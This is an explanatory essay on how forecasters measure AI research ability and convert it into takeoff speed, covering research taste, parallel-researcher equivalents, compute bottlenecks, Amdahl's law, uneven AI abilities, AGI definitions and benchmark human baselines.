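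Go also has a rating scale that extends beyond the best human. Elo ratings depend on the results of games, and programs can play each other, so a program's rating can keep rising after humans are no longer useful opponents. But new training methods don't win or lose against each other as clearly.

### Measuring the lead in chip time

*TasteVal* comes closest to such a scale for research. Because Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste in chip time, they can place an AI above the best human without imagining more humans. The best model they tested, Claude Opus 5.5, had 2.3 times the taste of the human baseline, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At a factor of 1.5 per SD, this puts it about 2 SD above the best expert on each problem, though the interval runs from 0.3 to 3.5 SD.

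The best of two or three experts is a much lower standard than the best of 1,000 researchers at an AI company. *TasteVal* also leaves out the choice of research direction, which the AI Futures Project counts as part of taste. This may be why Lifland and colleagues, after fitting their model to evidence of faster progress at Anthropic, got a much lower estimate of AI's taste in September 2026. In the median case, it only matched a median researcher's.

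Even on a ratio scale, the rate of progress depends on the measure. Measured in chip time, the best models' taste has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, when the trend became much steeper. Measured by final score, it has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no change in the trend. Both can be true if scores rise slowly towards the end of a project. An expert may have to double the chip time to gain the last 2%, so a model that gains it without the extra time has twice the taste by the first measure but a barely better score. If the trends continued for a year, taste would rise 16-fold by the first measure and less than twofold by the second. The first is the right measure for takeoff models, in which taste multiplies experiment compute, but a company that only wanted the best final result would notice the second.

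## How many ordinary researchers equal one genius?

The simple formula for the pace of progress has only one term for labour, L, so forecasters who use it have to express the number of AI copies, their speed and their ability in the same unit. They usually use the *parallel-researcher equivalent*, the number of ordinary researchers working side by side who would speed up progress as much as the AI does.

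In Greenblatt's example, a tenfold gain in effective compute yields 3 times as many copies running at 1.25 times the speed, which counts as 3.75 times as many researchers. Each copy also becomes about 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) more able, and a forecaster has to convert that gain into an equivalent increase in researchers before combining it with the 3.75. If the forecaster decides that one SD is worth tripling the researchers, then 1.2 SDs are worth 3.7 times as many, and the total gain is 14-fold.

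Each part of that sum rests on an assumption. Counting copies as people is valid only if two copies of an AI duplicate each other's work no more than two colleagues do, although copies of one model presumably think more alike. To count extra speed as extra people, we have to assume that one mind achieves as much in 50 hours as 50 minds do in one hour each. Converting greater ability into a number of people makes sense only if enough ordinary researchers could match a better one.

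*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes how many recent models of AI progress leave out ability. They start with an AI that already does research as well as a human, then multiply a company's computing power by the AI's efficiency to get the amount of AI labour. Intelligence is harder to measure because it has no agreed scale. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Counting researchers avoids this problem because ten are always twice as many as five. But Ord points out that such a model describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He considers it something of a lower bound, since the AI could also use its research to become more intelligent.

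### Davidson's exchange rate

Davidson does include ability, and he thinks smarter AI will probably contribute more to progress than additional copies. He starts from evidence on how much a small increase in ability raises researchers' productivity today, and asks how many extra researchers would have the same effect. In his illustration, raising ability by one standard deviation speeds up progress 1.5 times, as would tripling the number of researchers working in parallel. He then assumes each further standard deviation has the same effect.

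These two numbers determine the parallelisation exponent λ:

$$3^{\lambda} = 1.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 1.5}{\ln 3} \approx 0.37$$

Now take a genius who makes progress ten times as fast as an ordinary researcher would. At 1.5 times per SD, that person is about 5.7 SD above the ordinary researcher. The equivalent number of ordinary researchers, N, has to satisfy N^λ = 10, so

$$N = 10^{1/\lambda} \approx 510$$

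The answer depends heavily on λ. If λ is 0.6, the same genius equals only 46 ordinary researchers, and if λ is 1, only 10. The genius is equally good in all three cases, but each extra colleague adds less when λ is lower, so a high headcount may mean only that large groups work badly.

The comparison is also easy to misread because it is between a whole staff of such geniuses and an equally large staff of ordinary researchers. If a company with 1,000 ordinary researchers replaced one of them with a genius worth 510, it would have the equivalent of about 1,500 researchers and make progress 16% faster. To make the whole company ten times as fast, one person would have to be worth about 510,000 ordinary researchers.

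Davidson accepts that there may be no number of average people who could achieve what a super-genius does. He also calls it extremely unrealistic to assume that each tripling of the number of literal copies would speed up progress 1.5 times, however many there already were. He uses the unit anyway because he expects the two errors to roughly cancel. His model converts the genius into 510 researchers, then uses the same λ to convert 510 researchers back into a tenfold speed-up. The number of researchers therefore drops out of the calculation, leaving only the assumption that each SD of ability speeds up progress 1.5 times.

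This defence is sound as long as the headcount is used only in this model. If another forecaster used the figure of 510 with a λ of 0.6, the genius would speed up progress 42 times instead of ten. The errors also don't cancel when a company adds actual copies, because the model then assumes that a real crowd would never run out of useful things to do.

The remaining assumption, that each SD is worth the same, could be wrong in either direction. Davidson gives one reason the gains might grow above the human range. The first AI to surpass everyone would easily find ideas that were nearly impossible for anyone before it to find, so nobody would have used them up. He suggests checking for this effect among humans by asking whether the gap between the 10th-best researcher and the best matters as much as the gap between the median and the best. The AI Futures Project's 12 survey answers showed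 almost no such increase towards the top, though that is very little evidence.

### Checking the rate against a survey

Davidson tested his assumptions with a second calculation. His model's median settings implied that a tenfold increase in effective training compute would make AI capable enough to speed up research by a factor of 4. The second calculation combined Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey of AI researchers with Greenblatt's estimate of how much effective compute separates a weaker expert from a stronger one, and it gave a factor of only 1.5 for the same increase.

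A reader then noticed that Davidson had used the wrong survey figure, 2.5, which is the gain over a company's actual staff. He was comparing an AI at the median with an AI at the top, so he needed 6.25, the gain over an all-median staff. Since 6.25 is 2.5 squared, the correction also squares the speed-up, from 1.5 to about 2.2. Davidson corrected the calculation.

A speed-up of 2.2 is still far below 4, and the gap is larger in headcount. With a λ of 0.37, progress 4 times as fast requires 43 times as many researchers, while progress 2.2 times as fast requires only 8.5 times as many. Davidson noticed that if using ten times the effective compute to make the AI smarter is worth only 8.5 times the researchers, a company would do better to run ten times as many copies of the AI it already has. He thought this seemed wrong, but conceded that he might have given ability too much weight.

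Both figures are uncertain. Greenblatt assumes that part of each tenfold gain goes into more copies and higher speed, so a company that put the whole gain into ability would get more than 2.2. The reader who found the mistake thought that 4 was still within a reasonable 90% range. The survey had only eight respondents, too few to rule out either figure.

### A million researchers, or 20,000 fast ones

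Greenblatt's own headcount, in his Redwood Research post, is for about the time when AI fully automates research at an AI company. He guesses that the company will be able to run 20,000 copies at once, each working at 50 times human speed, and multiplies the two to get 1 million human research scientists. The figure of 50 is itself a product:

- 3 times from working around the clock without getting tired
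- 5 times from thinking faster
- 2 times from better coordination
- 2 times from adjusting how much computing each step gets, and handing some work to a cheaper, faster model

These factors multiply to 60, which Greenblatt rounds down, partly because he worries he is overestimating. He expects effective compute to grow a millionfold over the following year, which would give the company about 20 million copies running at 200 times human speed, equivalent to 4 billion people working at human speed.

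The figure of 1 million counts copies without adjusting for their quality. Each copy is at about the level of the 10th-best human AI researcher. If that makes it 6.25 times as productive as a median researcher at an AI company, like the best person in the survey, Davidson's method counts it as about 140 median researchers at a λ of 0.37, or 21 at a λ of 0.6. The 1 million copies are then equivalent to about 140 million or 21 million median researchers, depending on λ. A forecast of "a million researchers" therefore means little unless the forecaster specifies how good they are.

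The product also leaves out an advantage of speed. Greenblatt suggests imagining a million people who can "combine 50 people into 1 person who thinks 50x faster". The fast person can do anything the 50 could by doing their tasks one after another, but the 50 can't always match the fast person, because many steps in research depend on the result of the step before. Suppose a proof has 50 steps that each take an ordinary researcher a week and build on the last. The fast researcher finishes in one week, while 50 ordinary researchers need nearly a year because only one of them can work at a time. They would also have to explain their results to one another, while the fast researcher would remember them.

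In the simple formula with a λ of 0.37, 50 times as many researchers make progress only 4.2 times as fast. If the researchers and all their experiments ran at 50 times the speed, progress would be 50 times as fast. By Davidson's method, a copy running at that speed would then be worth 40,000 ordinary researchers, not 50.

But faster thinking doesn't speed up the experiments. Chan and colleagues report that the largest training runs can take three months or more, and an AI that needs the result has to wait. The fast copies may also be slower than the product suggests, because only a factor of 5 in Greenblatt's 50 comes directly from quicker thought, and the factor of 2 for coordination wouldn't help a copy working alone. A fast copy is therefore worth between 50 and 40,000 researchers, depending on how much of the work is thinking.

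### Ideas that more people won't find

Some economists deny that greater numbers of researchers can make up for lower ability at all. The standard formula implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli (2026) points this out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and considers it implausible.

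Tadepalli splits research into tasks instead. An AI's capability is the share of tasks it can do at all, and its efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing. More copies can't fully make up for the tasks that only humans can do, because plentiful work on some tasks only partly compensates for scarce work on others. Under his central estimate of how far it compensates, unlimited AI labour would raise a company's research capacity at most 5.9-fold if AI can do half the tasks, and at most about 370-fold if it can do 90%.

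He admits that quality and quantity remain interchangeable within each task, so an AI that does a task brilliantly counts the same as one that does it adequately at a low enough cost. He finds this easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole. Treating them as interchangeable is reasonable for fixing bugs, but choosing what to study is also a task, and Radford's advantage over the students may be greatest there.

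Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why numbers might fail even on a single problem. They compare the possible improvements to an algorithm with apples on a tree. A human can reach all of them, while a robot, which stands for an AI agent, can reach only those below a certain height:

$$\text{apples remaining} = h\,e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-h)\,e^{-r_H x_H}$$

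Here h is the share of apples within the robot's reach. The x's are the amounts of human and AI effort, and the r's are the rates at which each finds apples. Both kinds of effort reduce the first term, which represents the low apples, but only human effort reduces the second, which represents the high ones.

Suppose half the apples are within the robot's reach. One human picks 40% of whatever is left on the tree, and one robot picks 80% of whatever is left on the low branches.

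| Number of pickers | Apples picked by humans alone | Apples picked by robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 48% |
| 3 | 78% | 49.6% |
| 10 | 99% | 50% |

One robot can match one human, but no number of robots can match two humans. The comparison also depends on who has already picked the tree, because a robot is very useful after only humans have picked it but almost useless right after other robots have finished.

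Cunningham and Shetty designed the model for AI agents and human researchers, but it also fits ordinary researchers and a genius if some ideas are beyond ordinary people. In Epoch AI's example, which works the same way, extra "very good" researchers keep finding the same two insights.

Some of the evidence comes from a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. One human contribution, a new training method called Muon, cut the training time by 21%. Two patches from AI systems each saved about 1%, one by using faster standard code and the other by merging two operations. Separately, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to a similar program over two days. About 20 of them helped, and together they cut the training time by 11%, though Karpathy didn't consider any of them groundbreaking research.

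These results date from March 2026 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to what agents can reach now. The apple-picking model implies that each new generation of AI will quickly make gains that earlier ones couldn't reach, then slow down. Its point that running more copies of an AI isn't the same as having a better one still holds.

The limit on reach is probably too strict for a crowd of people. Cunningham and Shetty assume that finding one apple doesn't make another easier to find, but in real research a modest result often puts a harder one within reach. Ordinary researchers also have different backgrounds, so a thousand of them can reach ideas that any one of them would miss. A thousand copies of one AI vary less. The parallel-researcher equivalent is therefore more believable for a crowd of humans than for AI copies, which are what forecasters use it to count.

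### When experiments are scarce

Even researchers who could think of every idea would need computing power to test them. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine labour L and research compute K into a single quantity of research effort, F:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

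γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight compute has. σ (sigma) is the *elasticity of substitution*, which sets how easily labour can replace compute. When σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. When it is below 1, the shortage puts a ceiling on F. (At exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ), which has no ceiling.) The pace of progress is then proportional to F to the power λ, where the simple formula has L.

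Suppose γ is 0.5 and a company starts with one unit each of compute and labour. If σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to 2KL/(K + L), which cannot exceed twice the compute. The table shows the effect of adding researchers but no chips.

| Labour | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | Research effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| 1 million | 2.00 | 250,000 |

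Whitfill and Wu treat all labour as equal in quality, but their formula can be extended to include research taste. Suppose everyone at the company with 100 units of labour gained a top researcher's taste and so learned 3.7 times as much from each experiment. The AI Futures Project estimates that this is the gap between top and median researchers. The change is equivalent to multiplying K by 3.7. If σ is 0.5, it raises research effort from 1.98 to 7.1. Hiring more ordinary researchers instead could never raise research effort above 2, so no number of them would match the improvement in taste at this company.

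The AI Futures Project objects to the headcount on similar grounds. Davidson and Houlden's model converts every gain, including gains in ability, into additional parallel workers, which the project calls "a much less natural unit than research taste quality". The project expects better research taste to be the main cause of any software-driven explosion. A unit based on the value of each experiment also stays meaningful when chips are scarce.

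Whether taste is the better unit depends partly on σ, though. If σ is well above 1, extra researchers remain useful, and a forecaster who counted only taste would miss much of what a million copies could do.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how much each company's compute per employee grew as wages rose relative to the price of compute. A company that responds strongly to this change in relative prices presumably finds it easy to replace labour with compute. They estimated σ at 2.58.

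They then repeated the calculation with K as the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and estimated σ at −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. The two estimates differ because computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, while experiments near the frontier became more expensive as the largest models grew.

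The data can't show which version is right, because there are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. In the version with frontier experiments, this means assuming that the number of experiments never changed.

The value of a large workforce depends heavily on whether researchers can learn what works in a large model from tests on small ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and that more research could plausibly improve these methods. If tests a thousandth the size of a full training run were reliable, a company could run a thousand of them with the computing power of one full run, and a large workforce would have far more to do.

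## Does a human scale fit an AI that is strong at some tasks and weak at others?

Equating an AI with a number of ordinary researchers assumes that it can do whatever an ordinary researcher does. Ranking humans relies on a similar assumption. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a company that hires someone for her excellent code can expect, without testing her, that she can also read a graph, remember last week's meeting and notice when an instruction makes no sense.

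An AI that writes excellent code may fail at other engineering tasks. An AI's skill at a task depends heavily on how much suitable training material exists and how easily a computer can check the answers. Neither has much to do with how hard people find the task.

AI abilities do rise together across models. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which many abilities of AI systems correlated highly with the amount of computing used to train them. A newer model therefore usually beats an older one at both mathematics and reading images. But these correlations only compare AIs with each other. The two abilities could correlate perfectly across models even if every model were far better than the best human at mathematics and worse than an ordinary adult at reading images.

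People can also look more uneven than AI models. *FlowBench* (2026) compares the two on questions about where objects are after one of them moves. People were right 87.2% of the time about relations, such as which object is closer, but only 71.3% about whether objects lie within a stated distance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2% and 85.6%, so its lead was about twice as large on distances. When a movement changed which object was in front, people scored only 54%, and all their wrong answers would have been right before the movement. The comparison is rough because the people and the models answered different subsets of the questions.

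### On average, at its best or at its worst

Suppose a genius engineer divides her time equally between four parts of her job. An AI can do each part as well as she can, but at a different speed.

| Part of the job | The AI's speed relative to hers |
|---|---|
| Writing code | 10 times |
| Finding faults | 2 times |
| Designing experiments | The same |
| Choosing what to study | A quarter |

This AI is ten times as fast as the genius engineer at its best, a quarter as fast at its worst, and 3.3 times as fast on average. None of these figures is a measure of how long it needs for the whole job. A project that takes her four weeks, one for each part, takes the AI 5.6 weeks, because it spends four of them choosing what to study. If she chose what to study and left the rest to the AI, they would finish in 2.6 weeks.

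### Amdahl's law

The general rule behind this example is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a share p of the work goes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, then

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If AI makes 80% of research work 100 times as fast and leaves 20% unchanged, work that took 100 days now takes 20.8, with 0.8 days for the faster part and 20 for the rest. Research as a whole goes about 4.8 times as fast, although the average speed-up across the work is about 80 times.

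Making the AI a million times as fast at the same 80% would raise the overall speedup only from 4.8 to 5. Doubling the speed of the other 20% instead would raise it to 9.3. Although companies mostly advertise their AI's strengths, a forecaster estimating how much an uneven AI will speed up research learns most from the tasks it does badly.

The law applies to a fixed mix of tasks, but in practice researchers would change the mix. If code takes almost no time to write and experiments are slow, a laboratory can prepare each experiment more carefully and run fewer of them, so the law underestimates the speedup. It overestimates the speedup if the AI can't do the remaining 20% of the work at all and no humans are left to do it, because the research then stops.

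### The dispute over AI 2027

AI 2027 estimates that a superhuman AI researcher would make AI research 25 times as fast, and a superintelligent AI researcher 250 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, a 25-fold speedup is impossible if more than 4% of the work stays at its old speed, and a 250-fold speedup is impossible if more than 0.4% does.

In an online discussion in 2025, a critic of the scenario imagined that AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. In this example, AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but hardly better at the last ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times as fast.

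The critic also thought the term "AI researcher" was too narrow. Building a better model takes people who collect data, maintain the computing clusters and test the model for safety, and many of them have never done the work of a machine-learning PhD. If a SAR can do only what such a PhD does, these other jobs will slow progress and the speed-ups should be smaller. If it can do all of these jobs, the critic expected it to take longer to build than the scenario allowed.

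A defender replied that the definition already covers the weakest necessary task, because a SAR must be able to do the best human researcher's job. An AI that is too bad at some part of that job isn't a SAR yet. The defender added that the definition at the time also required a SAR to work 30 times as fast as a person. Even if it were no better than people at the last 1% of the work, it would do that work 30 times as fast, which raises the limit from 100 to 3,000. One scenario author softened the reply slightly, saying that a SAR may be worse than people at some activities, but not at many and not by much.

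The defender was right that an AI's weak spots can't refute a definition that excludes AIs with serious weak spots. They can delay when an AI meets the definition, and the critic agreed that this was a large part of the disagreement. The argument from speed is weaker now that the AI Futures Project has dropped the 30-fold requirement, which it did in December 2025. That argument was always incomplete because, as the critic pointed out, a huge number of fast AIs that choose bad experiments might be worth very little.

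Another participant used Amdahl's law to argue the reverse, that an AI worse than people at most activities could still finish much sooner. Suppose a project has 200 activities that can be done in parallel, and people need one year for each of 199 and 100 years for the last. An AI that is half as fast as people at the 199 but 100 times faster at the last would finish in two years instead of 100. The critic replied that AI research contains no activity like that. This seems right, but some other fields come closer. In mathematics, for example, a problem can stay open for 80 years because nobody finds the key step.

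### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure the unevenness directly. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They score AI on ten abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the standard model of human mental abilities, which psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI.

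GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with this profile:

| Ability | GPT-5's score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 10 |
| Reading and writing | 10 |
| General knowledge | 9 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 7 |
| Hearing | 6 |
| Working memory | 4 |
| Retrieving what it knows | 4 |
| Vision | 4 |
| Speed | 3 |
| Storing new memories | 0 |

These results are old for this field. The project's page, also titled *A Definition of AGI*, still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026.

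The total can mislead. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an AI could score 90% with no ability to store new memories, and they recommend publishing the profile alongside the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the plain average with a family of averages:

$$\text{score}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Each s is the score for one of the n abilities, and p sets how much a strength can make up for a weakness. At p = 1 the formula gives the plain average. As p falls, weak abilities count for more, until only the weakest one matters. At p = −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean, which Amdahl's law also uses to combine speeds.

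Fourati calculates a plain average (p = 1) of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published total. The geometric mean (p = 0) is reported as 16%, the harmonic mean (p = −1) is 0%, and the average over all values of p from 1 to −1 is 24%. The 16% is an artefact of replacing GPT-5's zero for memory with one millionth, which Fourati does because any zero makes a geometric mean zero. Using one billionth would have given about 8%. The 24% also depends partly on this arbitrary choice.

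The strict averages also exaggerate progress when a score rises above zero. If GPT-5's memory score rose from 0 to 3 out of 10 and nothing else changed, its plain average would rise from 57% to 60%, while its geometric mean would rise from 0% to 54%.

Neither average is right for every job, because a weakness matters only if the job needs that ability and there is no workaround. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". For example, an AI that can't store memories can reread its notes before every step. They argue that this is expensive, breaks down over days or weeks and creates an illusion of generality. That is a fair objection to calling the AI a general intelligence. But for a forecaster measuring research labour, an engineer with a terrible memory and excellent notes is still an excellent engineer, as long as rereading the notes doesn't cost too much.

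ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles without instructions, shows how much notes can matter and how quickly an AI weakness can shrink. A definition that used poor performance on these puzzles to tell AI from people would have lasted about six months. In the months after the puzzles' release in March 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to the blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes of its choice. With software that also preserved the model's reasoning between steps, it scored 99.9%. According to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化*, GPT-6 Astra solved 96% of the levels in fewer moves than the median person who completed them.

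Hendrycks and colleagues require full marks on all ten abilities, so an AI that excels at only nine doesn't meet their definition of AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, classes this as demanding parity across the whole profile. Forecasts that use the score can set a lower threshold. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, gives a 50% chance of a score of 95% or more by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. An AI could score 95% with full marks for nine abilities and half marks for memory.

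In March 2026, Google DeepMind's researchers also proposed ten abilities for comparing AI with people. Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* that an AI has to match at least the median adult on each one. The researchers take the median from a sample of adults with at least a secondary education. An AI could therefore pass without being exceptional at anything.

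Neither framework can identify a genius. GPT-5 already scores 10 out of 10 for mathematics under the first, so a model that proved a famous conjecture could not score higher. Raising the standard to genius level on all ten abilities wouldn't help, because probably no human would meet it.

### Easy questions, answered every time

An AI's performance can also vary from one attempt to the next. In November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. In one question, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them.

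The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also grouped the questions into families of four similar ones and gave credit for a family only if a model was consistently right on all four across repeated tries. By that measure, the five models averaged 86%. When one success among the repeated tries was enough, all five scored 100%, so they evidently had the ability but were inconsistent.

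These numbers don't measure how often AI fails at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models got wrong, so it favors easy tasks that are hard for AI. And "most people can answer" doesn't mean that people always answer correctly.

Still, inconsistency matters for long projects. An AI that gets each step right 97% of the time has only a 22% chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake. In programming, automatic tests catch many of the mistakes, and the AI can try again. Nobody has such a test for whether a research direction is good, so choosing a bad one can waste months.

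Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. AI research mostly involves text, code and numbers, so an AI that miscounts coffee mugs could still be an excellent researcher. The defender of AI 2027 thought a SAR would have to beat people at basically everything except vision.

### Good students and Einsteins

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thinks AI has a much more important weakness. In *The Einstein AI model*, he responds to Amodei's country of geniuses by predicting that current methods will instead produce "a country of yes-men on servers". Wolf was a straight-A student and MIT accepted him for a doctorate, but when he started doing research he was shocked to find himself mediocre at it. He could answer any question his professors set but struggled to come up with ideas that weren't already in a book.

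Wolf concludes that a genius isn't just a better version of a good student. Einstein assumed, against common sense, that the speed of light is the same for every observer, and Copernicus put the Sun at the centre when nearly everyone thought otherwise. Wolf says AI benchmarks reward good students because they contain hard questions with known answers. He would prefer to test a model on a recent discovery that it doesn't know about and see whether it asks the right questions.

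Wolf and Amodei draw opposite conclusions from the 25-year delay before anyone proposed using CRISPR to edit genes. Amodei takes the delay as a sign that more talent would speed up discovery. Wolf thinks it shows how rare the necessary kind of thinking is, and he doubts that more good students would have helped.

His evidence about people is weak. He mentions that Einstein failed his first entrance exam for the university in Zurich, but Einstein was 16, about two years younger than the usual applicant, and did very well in mathematics and physics. He failed because of his other subjects, which is better evidence against judging people by their weakest ability than against expecting much of good students. The study of mathematically precocious children also found that, even within the top 1%, higher scores at 13 predicted more patents and publications.

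Wolf's claims about AI have faced a harder test since his March 2025 essay. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the number of such pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points, but the model showed that it can grow faster than that. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians checked the proof.

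In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI published the proof with a computer-checked version. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room one needs to turn a needle in every direction. Mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before. Kelly and colleagues also mention a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check.

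Wolf had predicted that AI would soon produce at least one proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, and that it wouldn't count. He also discounts the 37th move that the program AlphaGo played against a Go champion, because the rules of Go had already set the question. In his view, an Einstein of Go would have invented the game. His standard in mathematics is to connect unrelated fields and open up a new one. Proving or disproving someone else's conjecture doesn't meet that standard, so the 2026 results don't refute his central claim.

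They do refute some of what he said in support of it. Wolf wrote that language models hadn't generated any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, and described them as filling the gaps between things people already know. That is no longer a believable description of what they can do. He also told Fortune (2025) that asking the question is the hard part of science and that the answer is then often "quite obvious". But Erdős's question was 80 years old and the local smoothing problem 35, and many very good mathematicians had tried to answer them. The Erdős result also meets one of Wolf's criteria, because the model's answer contradicted what its training data suggested.

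His standard would exclude many humans too. Few people would deny that Maryna Viazovska is a genius, but she won a Fields Medal in 2022 largely for answering a question that others had asked, how to pack spheres most densely in eight dimensions. Asking questions and answering them are separate abilities, and an AI can be better than any human at one without matching a good researcher at the other.

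Much of the work at an AI company starts from a question that someone has already asked, such as how to train the same model with half the computing power. An AI that only answers questions could be very valuable for this work. But it would still depend on people to notice when the whole approach is wrong, and under Amdahl's law, even a small amount of work left to people could limit how fast the company moves.

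### Definitions that survive uneven ability

A definition is useful to a forecaster if knowing that an AI meets it tells them roughly how much research the AI can do. A single rank doesn't do this when the AI is much better at some tasks than others. "Better than 99.9% of engineers" may be true of an AI's code and false of its judgement, and readers can't tell from the number which one the forecaster measured. An average across tasks has the same problem. Judging an AI by its best task is worse, because a program that only plays Go would then count as a genius.

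Headcounts fail for a similar reason. A million AI copies that write superb code but can't choose experiments count as a million researchers for coding and zero for choosing experiments, but the simple formula has only one labor term, L. The AI Futures Project's model handles this better because it tracks coding and research taste separately.

When a definition requires an AI to do nearly everything, it matters which tasks the AI can still fail at. TED-AI has to automate 95% of remote jobs, and Amodei's powerful AI has to surpass Nobel laureates in "most relevant fields". If people still have to do 5% of the work in AI research at their usual speed, research can go at most 20 times as fast, however good the AI is at the rest.

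The original definition of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) still works for an uneven AI, because an AI with a crippling weakness can't do the best researcher's whole job. Its drawback, which the definition of a superhuman coder shares, is that an uneven AI meets it late, perhaps years after the AI has transformed a laboratory.

The November 2026 version of SAR works for an AI with uneven abilities, and nobody has to list the tasks, because a company that imagines firing all its researchers has to consider everything they do. If the AI can't do something essential, the work stops, and the company would rather have the humans. The company loses nothing if the AI is bad at something the research doesn't require, such as counting coffee mugs.

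Anthropic's threshold for the pace of progress also works for an uneven AI, but it measures how fast the company moves with both human researchers and AI, not whether the AI could replace any one researcher. When Anthropic declared the threshold met, it still employed human researchers, who could do whatever its models did badly.

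## Which humans do current tests compare AI systems with?

A company doesn't need to measure anyone to imagine firing all its researchers, but people outside the company need tests. Each test compares AI with particular humans, and few of them resemble the top researcher in forecasters' definitions.

| Evidence | The humans | Time they had | What matching them means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Contractors with about five years' experience | Seconds to more than 8 hours per task | Completing, half the time, a task that takes them this long |
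| Expenditure horizon | Two leading contributors to a public contest | 5 to 40 hours per improvement | Achieving as much for the same money |
| *TasteVal* | The best of two or more experts on each problem | Up to 120 hours | Reaching the expert's score with the same chip time |
| *TASTE* | Ten AI safety researchers | About 10 minutes per proposal | Agreeing with one of them as often as the others do |
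| Staff surveys | An imagined entry-level researcher | None | Staff believe the AI could replace that person |

### Time horizon

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR measures it by giving people and AIs the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one task, described by Understanding AI, programmers need about eight hours to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips. METR then fits a curve of this kind to each model's results:

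$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. The AI usually works several times faster than the human, so a two-hour horizon describes how difficult the task is, not how long the AI runs.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the humans as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR didn't look for the best engineer at a laboratory. The humans get the same instructions as the AI and work as fast as they can. They don't know the project beforehand, so METR suggests treating a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. An engineer who already knew the code would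 often need less time.

Suppose three contractors finish a task in 2, 4 and 8 hours. METR takes the geometric mean, which is 4 hours. If an AI completes tasks like this half the time, its horizon is 4 hours. If METR had hired only people like the fastest contractor, the same AI would have a horizon of 2 hours. This holds for the whole set of tasks because, in the formula, the chance of success depends only on the ratio of the human time to the AI's horizon. If every human were twice as fast, the same successes and failures would give half the horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the recent doubling time of horizons at about 129 days, so at that rate AI systems would take about four months to make up the difference.

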